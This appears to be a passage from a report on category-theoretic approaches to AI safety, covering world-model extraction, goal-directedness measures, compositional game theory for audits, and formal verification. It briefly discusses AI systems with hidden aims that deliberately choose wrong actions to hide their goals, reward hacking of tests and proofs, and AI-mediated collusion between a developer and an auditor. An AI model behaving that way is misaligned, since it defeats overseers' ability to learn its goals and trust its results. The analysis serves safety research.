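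√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives a procedure for estimating a probability from an agent's choices, even if the agent never states one. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time. The experimenter offers it a choice of two goals. Either it raises its left arm, presses the button ten times, and succeeds if the door opens at most six times, or it raises its right arm, presses the button ten times, and succeeds if the door opens more than six times. The chances of success are 35% and 65%, so a good robot raises its right arm. If the limit is seven openings instead of six, the chances become 62% and 38%, and the robot raises its left arm. The procedure takes the limit at which the robot switches, seven, subtracts 0.5, and divides by the ten presses to give an estimate of 0.65. With a hundred presses, the robot switches at seventy and the estimate is 0.695.

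Ten presses require a goal with 21 sub-goals, and a hundred require 201. For an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of 201 sub-goals, the theorem guarantees that the door's probability can be estimated to within 0.05. Even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it achieves long enough goals at some fixed fraction of the best rate. The argument uses only the agent's choices, so it also applies to a lookup table that lists good choices for every goal.

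Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for its next step need not have learned any of the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. The theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat for this reason, and also because nobody can give a thermostat hundreds of different goals.

The experiment used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most 5 possible outcomes. Richens and colleagues trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount, and recovered the outcome probabilities with a simplified procedure. The average error was 0.171 for the least trained agents on short goals and 0.031 for the most trained on long ones. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption.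 This is encouraging evidence that the procedure is robust.

However, the agents already planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist, but doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model develop one. The 0.031 figure is also hard to judge, because if the average includes outcomes that can't happen, guessing zero for every transition would score 0.05.

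Richens and colleagues suggest that extracted models could help to check an AI's plans, and they cite the guaranteed-safety work of Dalrymple and colleagues. This would connect the agency route to the world-model route, since a capable agent might supply the model that human experts can't write. But the approach could fail for rare events, because the error bound can be larger than the probability being estimated. If pressing the button has a one in a thousand chance of starting a fire, the bound for the same 10% agent is 0.0033, more than three times that probability. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned anything about the fire, although a safety certificate most needs to cover rare disasters.

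The procedure also assumes that the agent pursues the goals it is given. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts well according to its own, possibly mistaken, model of the world, the same queries recover that model. But a system with a hidden aim might deliberately choose the wrong action. The theorem recovers a world model for someone who already knows the agent's goal, but an overseer wants to find out what the goal is. The theorem is also hard to apply to language models in practice, because they don't see the full state of their surroundings and nobody has a finite list of the states those surroundings could be in.

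### Measures of goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent by this definition. The thermostat together with the engineers who made it does count as an agent, because they would have reversed its rule. Biehl and Virgo note that their own approach differs in considering only the finished machine, not how it came about. A rock is not an agent under either description, while a company that changes its prices when its customers change their habits is one.

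This definition handles the four cases better than the others. It also distinguishes the two interpretations of the thermostat, because applying it involves changing what the heater does and observing the response. The drawback is that someone must be able to change the system's environment and let the system adapt, which for a large network could mean retraining it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) defines a score instead of a yes-or-no test. The score is how much better a system's choices can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some amount of noise, than by guessing uniformly. A thermostat that always makes the right one of two choices scores one bit per choice. One that chooses at random scores zero, and so does a rock, because guessing is already perfect when there is only one option. The score falls smoothly as errors become more common,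 so a one in a million fault makes almost no difference.

The score still depends on which goals one considers. If a goal may concern the thermostat's own inputs and outputs, any deterministic behaviour gets the maximum score under the scripted goal of McGregor and colleagues. The measure is informative only when somebody restricts the candidate goals to things worth caring about, such as room temperature. McGregor and colleagues raise the same difficulty for an earlier Bayesian method by Orseau and colleagues, which classifies systems as agents or devices and assumes that the classes are already well defined.

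*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tests language models in a more practical way. It measures a model's ability at each part of a task, then compares its performance on the whole task with what those abilities should allow. A model that does worse than it could is not fully using its abilities for the goal. Most of the models tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately. These models are now well over a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. The method remains useful because it needs no access to the network's insides and no theory of what an agent is. But it only measures how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal the experimenter chose, and a model might fall short because it is pursuing something else or because it is unreliable.

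### What a categorical definition would have to predict

A definition built from lenses or frames is most likely to improve on these simpler tools when a system has several parts. Suppose a building has a heater that runs whenever the temperature is below 22 degrees and an air conditioner that runs whenever it is above 18. Each scores well for a sensible goal when tested alone. If they are equally powerful and share a room, the temperature settles between the two limits and both run all day. An observer who watched only the electricity meter might conclude that the building's goal is to use electricity.

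Computing a score on the joined system would reveal this afterwards. A categorical theory should predict it beforehand from the two machines' goals and their wiring, as Capucci and Myers's rule does for whether joined machines stay safe. Companies that run many language-model agents together could use such a rule, since they can test each agent separately but can't test every combination. No such theorem exists yet for goals. McGregor and colleagues list interacting systems among the extensions they would most like to see. Open games already describe how players' objectives combine, but someone has to supply the objectives.

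The theory would also have to tolerate noise, which the belief definition doesn't, and rank the interpretations it permits. In a fair test, one team would train networks towards goals known only to that team. A second team would use the categorical theory to infer the goals from a limited sample of behaviour, then predict what each network does after a change in, for example, the effect of its actions or the other systems it is connected to. These predictions would have to be better than those made using the score of MacDermott and colleagues or by extrapolating from past behaviour. Most of the work on interpreting machines as agents has come from academic researchers, with support from small organisations such as Charles University's Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, and they rarely have trained networks of this kind. Richens and colleagues and several of the people who developed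 the measures work at a company that has them.

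## Compositional game theory and the governance of AI systems

A test that revealed an AI system's goals would help only if somebody had a reason to run it and the authority to act on the result. The governance route is about the rules that supply both. The main organization working on this, the CyberCat Institute, began as a network of researchers in 2022 and became a non-profit, the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics, in 2024. Its stated mission is to develop theory and software "for governing systems that learn and make decisions". It also incubates companies that want to sell the technology.

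An audit regime or a market is a game in the economist's sense, because each party's payoff depends on what the others do. If designers could assemble models of such games from reusable parts, they could test a rule in software before imposing it on anyone. The research would have to produce a method that correctly works out the behaviour of the combined game. For that method to improve governance, real players would have to behave like the modelled ones, and regulators would have to use the models and write better rules with them than without them.

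### Joining two decisions

*Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) introduced the open game, which has a set Σ of strategies and three rules. The play rule takes a strategy and an observation x and gives a move y. The coplay rule takes the strategy, the observation and the payoff that comes back, and gives a value for whoever moved earlier. For each strategy, these two rules form a lens. The third rule picks out best responses given a *context*, which is the observation and a function k that gives the payoff of every possible move. A strategy is in equilibrium in a context if no player could do better by changing only their own part of it.

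Suppose an AI developer chooses whether to cut corners on safety testing while an auditor chooses whether to inspect. The developer gains 3 by cutting corners, but is fined 5 if the auditor inspects. The auditor loses 1 by inspecting and gains 2 if the inspection catches the developer cutting corners. The entries below give the developer's payoff first.

| | Auditor inspects | Auditor stays away |
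|---|---|---|
| Developer cuts corners | −2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Developer complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player is a small open game with one decision, and the table is the function k. When the two games run side by side, the joining rule builds the developer's context by holding the auditor's move y₂ fixed and reading off the developer's share:

k₁(y₁) = first entry of k(y₁, y₂).

If the auditor inspects, the developer's context assigns −2 to cutting corners and 0 to complying, so the best response is to comply. The developer's move determines the auditor's context in the same way. The rule has to use best responses in every possible context because the equilibria of a joined game are generally not made up of equilibria of its parts. Ghani and colleagues state a theorem that simultaneous decisions joined in this way have exactly the same Nash equilibria as the ordinary game, as long as no player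 randomizes.

This game has no such equilibrium. If the developer complies, the auditor stops inspecting, the developer then cuts corners, the auditor inspects again, and the developer goes back to complying. The players therefore have to randomise, and *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (2020) extended open games to allow this. If the auditor inspects with probability q, the developer's average payoff from cutting corners is 3 − 5q, which is zero when q is 0.6. If the developer cuts corners with probability p, the auditor's average payoff from inspecting is 2p − 1, which is zero when p is 0.5. So neither player can gain by changing strategy when the auditor inspects 60% of the time and the developer cuts corners half the time.

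### Changing a rule

If the fine rises to 10, cutting corners is worth 3 − 10q, so inspections fall to 30%. Corner-cutting stays at 50%, because it depends only on the auditor's cost and reward. The share of cases in which the developer cuts corners and gets away with it therefore rises from 20% to 35%, while the share in which the auditor catches it falls from 30% to 15%. A regulator who looked only at the records might wrongly conclude that the higher fine had halved corner-cutting.

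Only the payoff function in the diagram has changed; the developer's decision, the auditor's decision and the wiring are the same. Other reforms replace other parts of the diagram.

| Reform | What the modeller replaces | Inspections | Corner-cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 60% | 50% |
| Fine of 10 | Payoff function | 30% | 50% |
| Reward of 4 for a catch | Payoff function | 60% | 25% |
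| Law fixes inspections at 40% | Auditor | 40% | 100% |
| Law fixes inspections at 40%, with a fine of 10 | Auditor and payoff function | 40% | 0% |
| Auditor announces a rate first | Auditor and order of moves | 60% | 100% |

The fine has no effect on corner-cutting when the auditor is free to respond, but it decides whether the developer cuts corners when the law sets the inspection rate. In the last row, an auditor whose income comes from catching violations earns most by announcing the highest inspection rate at which the developer still cuts corners.

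Composition saves the effort of rewriting a game's model when one part changes, but someone still has to work out the equilibrium again, because a change to one player's payoffs can alter what everybody else does. Safety certificates, by contrast, can survive the replacement of one part.

When one player moves first, the 2016 definition of equilibrium can accept empty threats. Suppose the auditor announces a rate, and the developer's strategy is to cut corners if the rate is exactly 20% and to comply otherwise. The auditor's best announcement is then 20%. The 2016 definition accepts this as an equilibrium because it checks the developer's reply only at the announced rate. The threat is empty because the developer would do better to cut corners at 10% or 40%. The probabilistic version rules it out by requiring a best reply at every point in the game. Real auditors and developers also meet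 repeatedly, which *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (2017) covers, and real players settle for nearly the best reply, which *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) allows for.

### The software and its uses

The institute's main software, the Open Game Engine, is a language for writing open games inside the programming language Haskell. It began as an equilibrium checker. According to *Symbolic Open Games*, a design note on the checker, the user supplies the game, a set of strategies, an initial state and a payoff function for each player. For each player in turn, the program holds the others' strategies fixed and tries every alternative move. Given the old strategies and the new fine, it should find that a developer who cuts corners half the time loses 1.5 on average and would lose nothing by complying. The checker can confirm the 30% figure only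 after someone proposes it.

The CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) describes how to adapt the engine to systems that learn. A payoff replaces the engine's yes-or-no answer, and an optimiser attached to the strategy wires adjusts the strategy to raise that payoff. Karachalias and van der Silk (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Open Games*, had already connected the engine's library to RLlib, a Python toolkit for reinforcement learning. A modeller can fix one player's strategy and train the other, with strong guarantees that training will settle. There are few such guarantees when both players are trained at once, although the institute's researchers say this usually works very well. Training might not settle in the audit game, because players who keep reacting to each other's last move cycle through the same choices forever.

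The researchers spent six months on a pilot with a major airline, pricing tickets taking competitors into account. Connecting flights give that market a natural compositional structure, and the researchers expected to outperform traditional models, but they published no figures showing that they did. The institute also has a grant from the Ethereum Foundation to analyse the incentives in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. One analysis, of a simplified staking protocol in which participants put up a deposit that they can lose, is the closest the institute's software has come to a system of enforcement. It is also a favourable case, because the contract's code states the deposits and penalties.

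### The safety proposals

Of the three posts that the CyberCat Institute files under AI safety, *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023) makes the fullest case for governance. It proposes to simulate markets and supply chains run by AI and use the findings to inform regulation. Since the engine lets a modeller swap the algorithm behind each player, a language model could replace a simple learner. The worry is that decisions that look independent may come from the same supplier's software, or from a single model that everybody consults.

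In the audit game, the joining rule lets each player change their choice while the other's stays fixed. But if the developer and the auditor both followed one AI system that maximised their combined payoff, it would have the developer cut corners and the auditor never inspect, since that combination has the highest total. A modeller can represent this by merging the two decisions into one, but has to know first that the players share a system.

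One finding supports the concern about shared software. Earlier research had found that simple pricing algorithms learn to charge more than the equilibrium price. The institute's researchers found that the overpricing depended heavily on the training method and disappeared when the algorithms trained independently in simulated markets. This finding could help a competition regulator decide what to ask a software supplier. The rest of the post is a plan, and it gives no measurement to support its claim that compositional models are a hundred times faster and cheaper to build.

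*How to Stay Locally Safe in a Global World* (CyberCat Institute, 2024) proposes a way to check whether a state machine will stay safe when other people's machines can alter its state. The method follows every path of influence through the network, but the post describes its proof as half-completed. A network with feedback has infinitely many such paths, so the method would need a further step to make checking practical.

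The third post proposes building fixed preferences into a network's architecture. The CyberCat Institute treats the questions of which states of the world are good, and how people should agree on them, as ones that others have already considered at length. This leaves out the possibility that people agree on something and later change their minds.

### Feedback when values change

Zargham and Hedges start from that possibility in *AI of Theseus*. The title alludes to the ship whose planks were all eventually replaced. They object that most institution design treats people's goals as fixed, although values and circumstances keep changing, and an institution that can't adapt will eventually need replacing altogether.

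In their formal problem, the AI is a function f_φ that turns an input x into a decision, where φ stands for its adjustable settings. Each affected person judges whether a decision is acceptable. The judgement may rest on context that the AI never sees and that the person can't put into words, but they know an unacceptable decision when they see one. A mechanism g collects the observed events E and updates the settings:

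φ⁺ = g(φ, E).

The mechanism could update after every complaint, but this invites manipulation and makes the system change erratically. It could instead collect complaints and update on a schedule, but this causes delay and sometimes wastes computation. Zargham and Hedges propose to study mechanisms between these extremes that are *input-output stable*, meaning roughly that limited inputs can't produce unlimited swings.

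A mechanism that adjusts a single number shows the trade-off between keeping up with what people want and resisting manipulation. Suppose the setting people want rises by 1 each month, and each month the mechanism closes a fraction g of the gap it observes. The gap eventually settles at 1/g, so the system trails by 2 if g is a half and by 10 if g is a tenth. Now suppose a campaign of false complaints exaggerates the gap by 20 in one month. The setting moves an extra 10 if g is a half but only 2 if g is a tenth. Both mechanisms are stable, so stability is no basis for choosing between them. Stability also doesn't protect a minority. If 60 people want a setting of 8 and 40 want 2, a mechanism that follows the majority will settle at 8.

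Zargham and Hedges list software for institution designers, a theoretical framework and empirical results among the expected outcomes. Nobody appears to have published any of them. The CyberCat Institute's *Open Game Engine* lists projects on the engine, smart contracts, pricing algorithms and theory, but none on governing AI. The proposal is also in tension with the idea of fixed preferences. If the architecture fixes a system's preferences regardless of what it learns, the developer can't update its settings to match a change in people's values and would have to build a new system.

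### Payoffs that nobody knows

The audit example depends on knowing that cutting corners is worth 3 to the developer. If it is worth 6 and the fine is 5, the developer cuts corners even when an inspection is certain. A regulator cannot look this value up, and the developer has an incentive to misstate it.

CyberCat Institute (2024) concedes the general point in a post on the usefulness of economic models. The start-up founder who wrote it would like to set prices from a demand curve but observes a handful of points at best. Most economists would have to abandon the pricing model at this stage. The founder proposes keeping it, adding a separate demand module that may be only a rough guess, and refining that module as data arrive. In the post, models range from "fables", which only help people think, to "algorithms", which make the decision, and a model is useful if it improves decisions at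 the margin. econpatterns, in *On modeling*, defends wrong models with the example of a flat map, which gets people to their destination although the Earth is curved.

This reply works well for the parts of the answer that don't depend on the missing number. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) reports that open games have already been extended to Bayesian games, in which players may not know one another's payoffs. Suppose a quarter of developers gain 2 from cutting corners and the rest gain 4, and the auditor can't tell them apart. In equilibrium the auditor inspects 80% of the time, the first group complies, and two thirds of the second group cut corners, so the overall rate is still half of all developers. A regulator who knows the auditor's incentives can therefore predict the rate of corner-cutting without knowing exactly what developers gain, provided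 the fine is large enough.

The reply is weaker where the data will never be available. An airline sells tickets every day and can correct its guess about demand within weeks, but a developer that skips a safety test does so rarely and in private. The model's structure can also be wrong, and the table of reforms shows that this does more damage than a wrong number. For example, whether a higher fine works depends on whether the auditor responds to incentives or follows a quota. Composition makes it easy to build both models but doesn't show which one describes the agency.

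Writing the models is also slow. The CyberCat Institute's *Mathematics for Governance Design* (2024) describes a workshop for social scientists and category theorists that the institute co-organised in Edinburgh in 2024. To turn a text into an open game, people have had to define the meaning of each word by hand, which doesn't scale beyond tiny examples. One hope is institutional grammar, which breaks written rules into standard parts, such as who must do what and what happens otherwise. It could be used to extract the fine from a statute automatically, but not the developer's gain, which isn't in the statute. The organisers said nobody should expect immediate technical results.

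### A trial on a real rule

The natural place to test compositional game theory is an inspection regime with years of records and a rule about to change. Modellers would publish their predicted rates of inspection and violation beforehand, with a range for each guessed payoff. Independent inspectors would then check a random sample of cases, since the regime's own records include only the violations it catches. The predictions should beat those of experienced inspectors and those of an economist who modelled the same game without dividing it into parts. At the next rule change, the team would replace only the part of the model that the rule affected. If they had to re-estimate the whole model, the modular structure would have saved them little work.

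AI players would need their own trial, because a language model may not respond to incentives as the optimiser in a simulation does. Researchers could have several agents play the audit game for real stakes, some using the same model and others different ones, and check whether the simulation correctly predicted when they would collude. A trial of the mechanism in *AI of Theseus* could have volunteers use a system for some months while their circumstances changed, with a hidden group paid to mislead it. Compared with a scheduled vote, the mechanism would have to track honest users faster, give the paid group less influence, and leave the minority no worse off.

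## What category theory adds to safety work, and whether it could speed up AI capabilities

Each categorical approach to AI safety competes with other methods. An economist can model an inspection regime as a whole, without compositional game theory, and engineers have proved properties of software for decades without category theory. A categorical method therefore has to do better than these alternatives, and it should not advance AI capabilities faster than it improves safety.

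### One framework for many kinds of model

In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, John Baez guessed that the programme uses category theory because software based on general abstract mathematics is "more flexible, yet also easier to formally verify". General mathematics is attractive because a theorem, such as Capucci and Myers's joining rule, needs only one proof. It can also be used in different subjects. Baez's work on joining systems, which his team uses to model epidemics, helped inspire the theory that Myers and Libkind are building for ARIA.

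A common framework helps people who combine many kinds of model or keep adding new ones, but it adds work for everyone else. By a rough count, directly linking every pair of the five established modelling languages that Ammann lists takes ten translations, while linking each language to one framework takes five. With ten languages, the numbers are 45 and 10. A project that uses only two languages needs one direct translation, or two if it goes through the framework.

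Ammann compares her most ambitious goal to Edgar Codd's relational model of databases. In earlier databases, a program often had to know how the data were stored and follow links from one record to the next. Codd described data as tables, with a few operations that obey algebraic laws. An SQL user states which records they want, and the database can rearrange the request into a faster one that is certain to give the same answer. Ammann hopes for a similar foundation for uncertain knowledge about systems made of parts, with AI agents as its heaviest users.

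The relational model is a good comparison in that it mainly made many applications easier to write, so no single demonstration could have shown its full value. But people adopted it only after years of work to make relational databases fast enough, and most of the comparable engineering for ARIA's framework remains to be done.

In a comment on Baez's post, Capucci made the more modest claim that much of the toolkit combines things that already exist, such as model checking, probabilistic languages and program verification, and that the innovation is mostly in doing all of it at once. If he is right, category theory should be useful for systems that need several of these together, and perhaps only for those.

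### What engineers verified without it

An operating system's kernel runs with full privileges, so a single mistake in it can expose everything on the machine. seL4 is a small kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a machine-checked proof that the C code meets its specification. Later proofs show that the compiled program matches the C and that the kernel can keep programs isolated from one another. All of these proofs assume that the hardware, the boot code and some hand-written assembly are correct.

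The kernel took 2.2 person-years to write and about 20 to prove correct, nine of which went into general tools and libraries. The proofs and specifications run to 480,000 lines. Ordinary use revealed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification revealed another 144. The whole effort cost $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 for a lower level of assurance.

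CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports a proof that CompCert's output behaves as the original C program does. By 2018, CompCert amounted to about 100,000 lines of program and proof and six person-years of work, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

CompCert has also been tested unusually well. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how John Regehr and his colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. The bugs they found in CompCert were only in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, they found none in the verified middle of the compiler, though every other compiler they tested had some there. This is strong evidence that a proof about software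 can hold for the software people run, and that the remaining errors will be in whatever the proof assumes to be correct.

Fisher and her co-authors describe HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme that applied these methods to vehicles. Professional attackers were first given six weeks with the original vehicles, and they took over a small quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, and proved that it was free of memory errors, ignored any message without valid credentials, and acted on every valid message it received. The attackers were given another six weeks and all the source code, but they could not break in by radio.

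In the next phase, the attackers were given full control of one compartment of the onboard computer, which ran Linux and a camera application. From there they destroyed the camera application during a flight, but the aircraft kept flying because seL4 isolated the compartments from each other. The same approach worked on a Boeing helicopter big enough for two pilots. These results come from the people who ran the programme and don't cover attackers with physical access to the vehicle, and six weeks without a break-in doesn't prove that the system is secure. Even so, few safety methods have been tested against such well-informed attackers. According to DARPA, parts of the US government and companies in defence and other industries have since adopted the tools.

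HACMS also used composition. One of its tools, AGREE, applied assume-guarantee reasoning to a whole vehicle about a decade before Capucci and Myers's paper. Fisher and colleagues suspect that modularity explains part of the difference in effort between CompCert and seL4. CompCert consists of more than ten independent passes, each with its own proof, whereas the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another. One change to seL4 touched less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proofs took a person-year. Composition saves much work when a system has separable parts, but it is much less clear that a better theory of composition would have helped with seL4.

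All these proofs concern software with definite states. The HACMS team proved that a valid command reaches the quadcopter's motor controller, but not that the aircraft stays up in a gust. Category theory is supposed to help with systems that combine software and physical motion, though conventional methods exist for these too, such as the Dutch nets for estimating the risk of mid-air collisions.

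### Proofs that AI writes

Verified software has been rare mainly because it takes so much expert time. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate from 2006 that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. AI is now reducing the time required, and this needs no new mathematical foundation because AI can work in existing proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. Gauss, from Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to check the proofs of which sphere packings are densest in 8 and 24 dimensions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), which surveys these systems, adds that Gauss worked from a blueprint prepared by people for dimension 8 but from the original paper for dimension 24.

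Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) report the most striking result for software in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, running as an ordinary coding agent, one lemma at a time. When a proof failed, the proof assistant returned the failed step, and the agent could try up to thirty times. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas they chose from the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. It also proved 217 about Rust's standard libraries, and all 318 in a collection where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight.

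People had already chosen these lemmas and arranged them so that each could build on earlier ones, which is a large part of the work. Most of the human proofs are also public, so the model may have seen them in training. And the results depend on the model and the set-up. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), for example, reports language models failing on a typical seL4 theorem even after several rounds of error messages.

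If proofs become easy to produce, category theory matters less as a way to save labour on them, and specifications become the bottleneck. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that a proof is only as trustworthy as the specification it establishes, and gives the example of a project that derived its specifications from existing test programs. Each specification covered only the sequence of calls in its test, so the proofs didn't cover a user who made the calls in another order. Ammann likewise expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions that people have to audit. The need for auditing may be the best remaining argument for the categorical tools. If a grid engineer can spot a missing hazard in a diagram but not in a thousand lines of Lean, the diagram is worth having even if AI writes every proof.

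### Verifying one system both ways

Two teams could test whether category theory is needed by modeling and verifying the same system, one with the categorical toolkit and the other with Lean or Rocq and ordinary engineering tools. The system should mix software, physics and chance, such as a battery controller for a small grid, because existing tools are good at plain software. Both teams would have the same requirements, the same AI assistants and equally experienced people. Independent judges would measure the hours, the computing costs and the errors left in each model, including hazards that the requirements mention only in passing. They would then change a requirement and measure again, because composition should save the most work when something changes. The teams would need to repeat this on several systems to spread out the time spent learning the framework.

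*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) makes a comparison of roughly this form, although neither side used category theory. Human experts had spent several months proving one translation step of a compiler correct. Claude Opus 4.6 then proved a closely related step, with human guidance but no human proof-writing. It produced about 7,800 lines in about 96 hours, against 5,300 lines for the older proof. The time saving is impressive, but the model had the human proof as a template, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from the AI. A fair trial would need two teams that can't see each other's proofs.

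### How the mathematics could speed up AI

A better theory of learning might produce more capable AI systems, whether or not they are safe. Baez's *Category Theorists in AI* reports that George Morgan founded Symbolica because he doubted that current deep learning could scale far enough, and that the investor Vinod Khosla put in another $30 million after the position paper on categorical deep learning. Morgan later fell out with the category theorists he had hired and fired some of them. For now, both the risk of speeding up capabilities and the benefit to safety look small, because categorical networks have not outperformed ordinary ones.

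Proof tools are a more immediate worry, because ARIA intends to offer them to AI companies. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that the companies are eager for hard new tasks to train their models on, and that tasks such as verifying a firewall could be invaluable. He argued that this kind of training is harder to cheat. A program meant to sort lists can pass three tests by storing the three answers, but a proof that it works must cover every list. Dalrymple called the arrangement a "win-win", since models better at proofs would also make ARIA's tools more useful.

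This is a good reason to prefer proofs to tests. Cheating is still possible, so Kan and colleagues had their system reject any attempt that assumed the conclusion as an axiom, left a gap marked as admitted, or dropped or altered the lemma. The larger problem is that training on a reward that is hard to cheat is also a good way to make a model more capable. Skill at proofs may also carry over to other tasks. Verification lets defenders show that their code has no mistakes of a given kind, but it also finds mistakes, such as the 144 defects in seL4, and an attacker can use it on other people's code.

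### The argument among category theorists

Baez decided not to join the programme, although it uses some of his mathematics. He dislikes hot topics and thinks AI is now used mainly to make rich and powerful people richer and more powerful. He wrote in August 2025 that the project might make AI better but could also have bad effects, and that he was watching with "profoundly mixed emotions".

Colin Rust replied that any AI research can serve both safety and capabilities. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Critics often cite it as safety work that advanced capabilities. Still, he argued, someone who aims at safety is more likely to promote it on balance than someone who aims at capabilities. Baez agreed, but pointed out that category theorists can also stay out of AI, or choose applications they expect to do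 good, such as measuring biodiversity. Rust's argument shows that safety research is a better choice than capabilities research, but not that it is better than working on epidemics.

Baez also saw the weakness in his own alternative, since mathematics developed for epidemics was already being used in AI. He refused to stop worrying and "let history sort out" the uses, but he felt that doing only harmless things, such as the mathematics of music, would be shirking his responsibility. Capucci, who works on the programme, agreed in his reply that category theorists work at a level of abstraction where nobody can rule out bad uses. He concluded that they should present their work in ways that encourage good applications, and be politically active. He described the programme as the next generation of control theory and gave balancing electricity grids as an example of a worthwhile use.

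Julian Rohrhuber wanted something stronger. In a mailing-list message that Baez passed on, he compared category theorists with the nuclear physicists of the 1950s, whose public manifesto helped lead to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He thought category theorists' responsibility was particularly concrete because AI is part of an arms race.

Capucci's point about abstraction is right for a theorem, which anyone can use once it is published. It is less persuasive for a toolkit with a set of training tasks, because ARIA knows who will use them and for what. Baez had found it reassuring that Dalrymple was designing a system to contain an AI and not the AI itself, but three months later Dalrymple was proposing to help train the AI.

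### The case for releasing the tools anyway

Ammann's thesis makes open or permissive licences the default for the toolkit, to encourage reuse, scrutiny and a community that can maintain it after ARIA's funding ends. Openness is especially important for a proof checker, because a regulator has little reason to accept a certificate that only its author can check. Keeping the toolkit secret would also withhold little from AI companies, because Lean and Rocq are free and any theorem stated in them can become a training task.

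This defence also weakens the case for the release. If the companies could easily find equivalent tasks elsewhere, the release does little harm, but it also does little to make models better at verification. If the tasks are invaluable, as Dalrymple suggested, they may speed up capabilities as well. That risk is most serious for physical and random systems, where tasks with a trustworthy checker are scarcer. ARIA could get some evidence before a release by training one copy of a small model on the toolkit's tasks and another on the same amount of ordinary coding, then comparing how well each plans, finds security holes and writes verified code. If the toolkit's tasks improved only verified coding, that would support the release. A broad improvement would be a reason to withhold the training tasks and publish only the checker.
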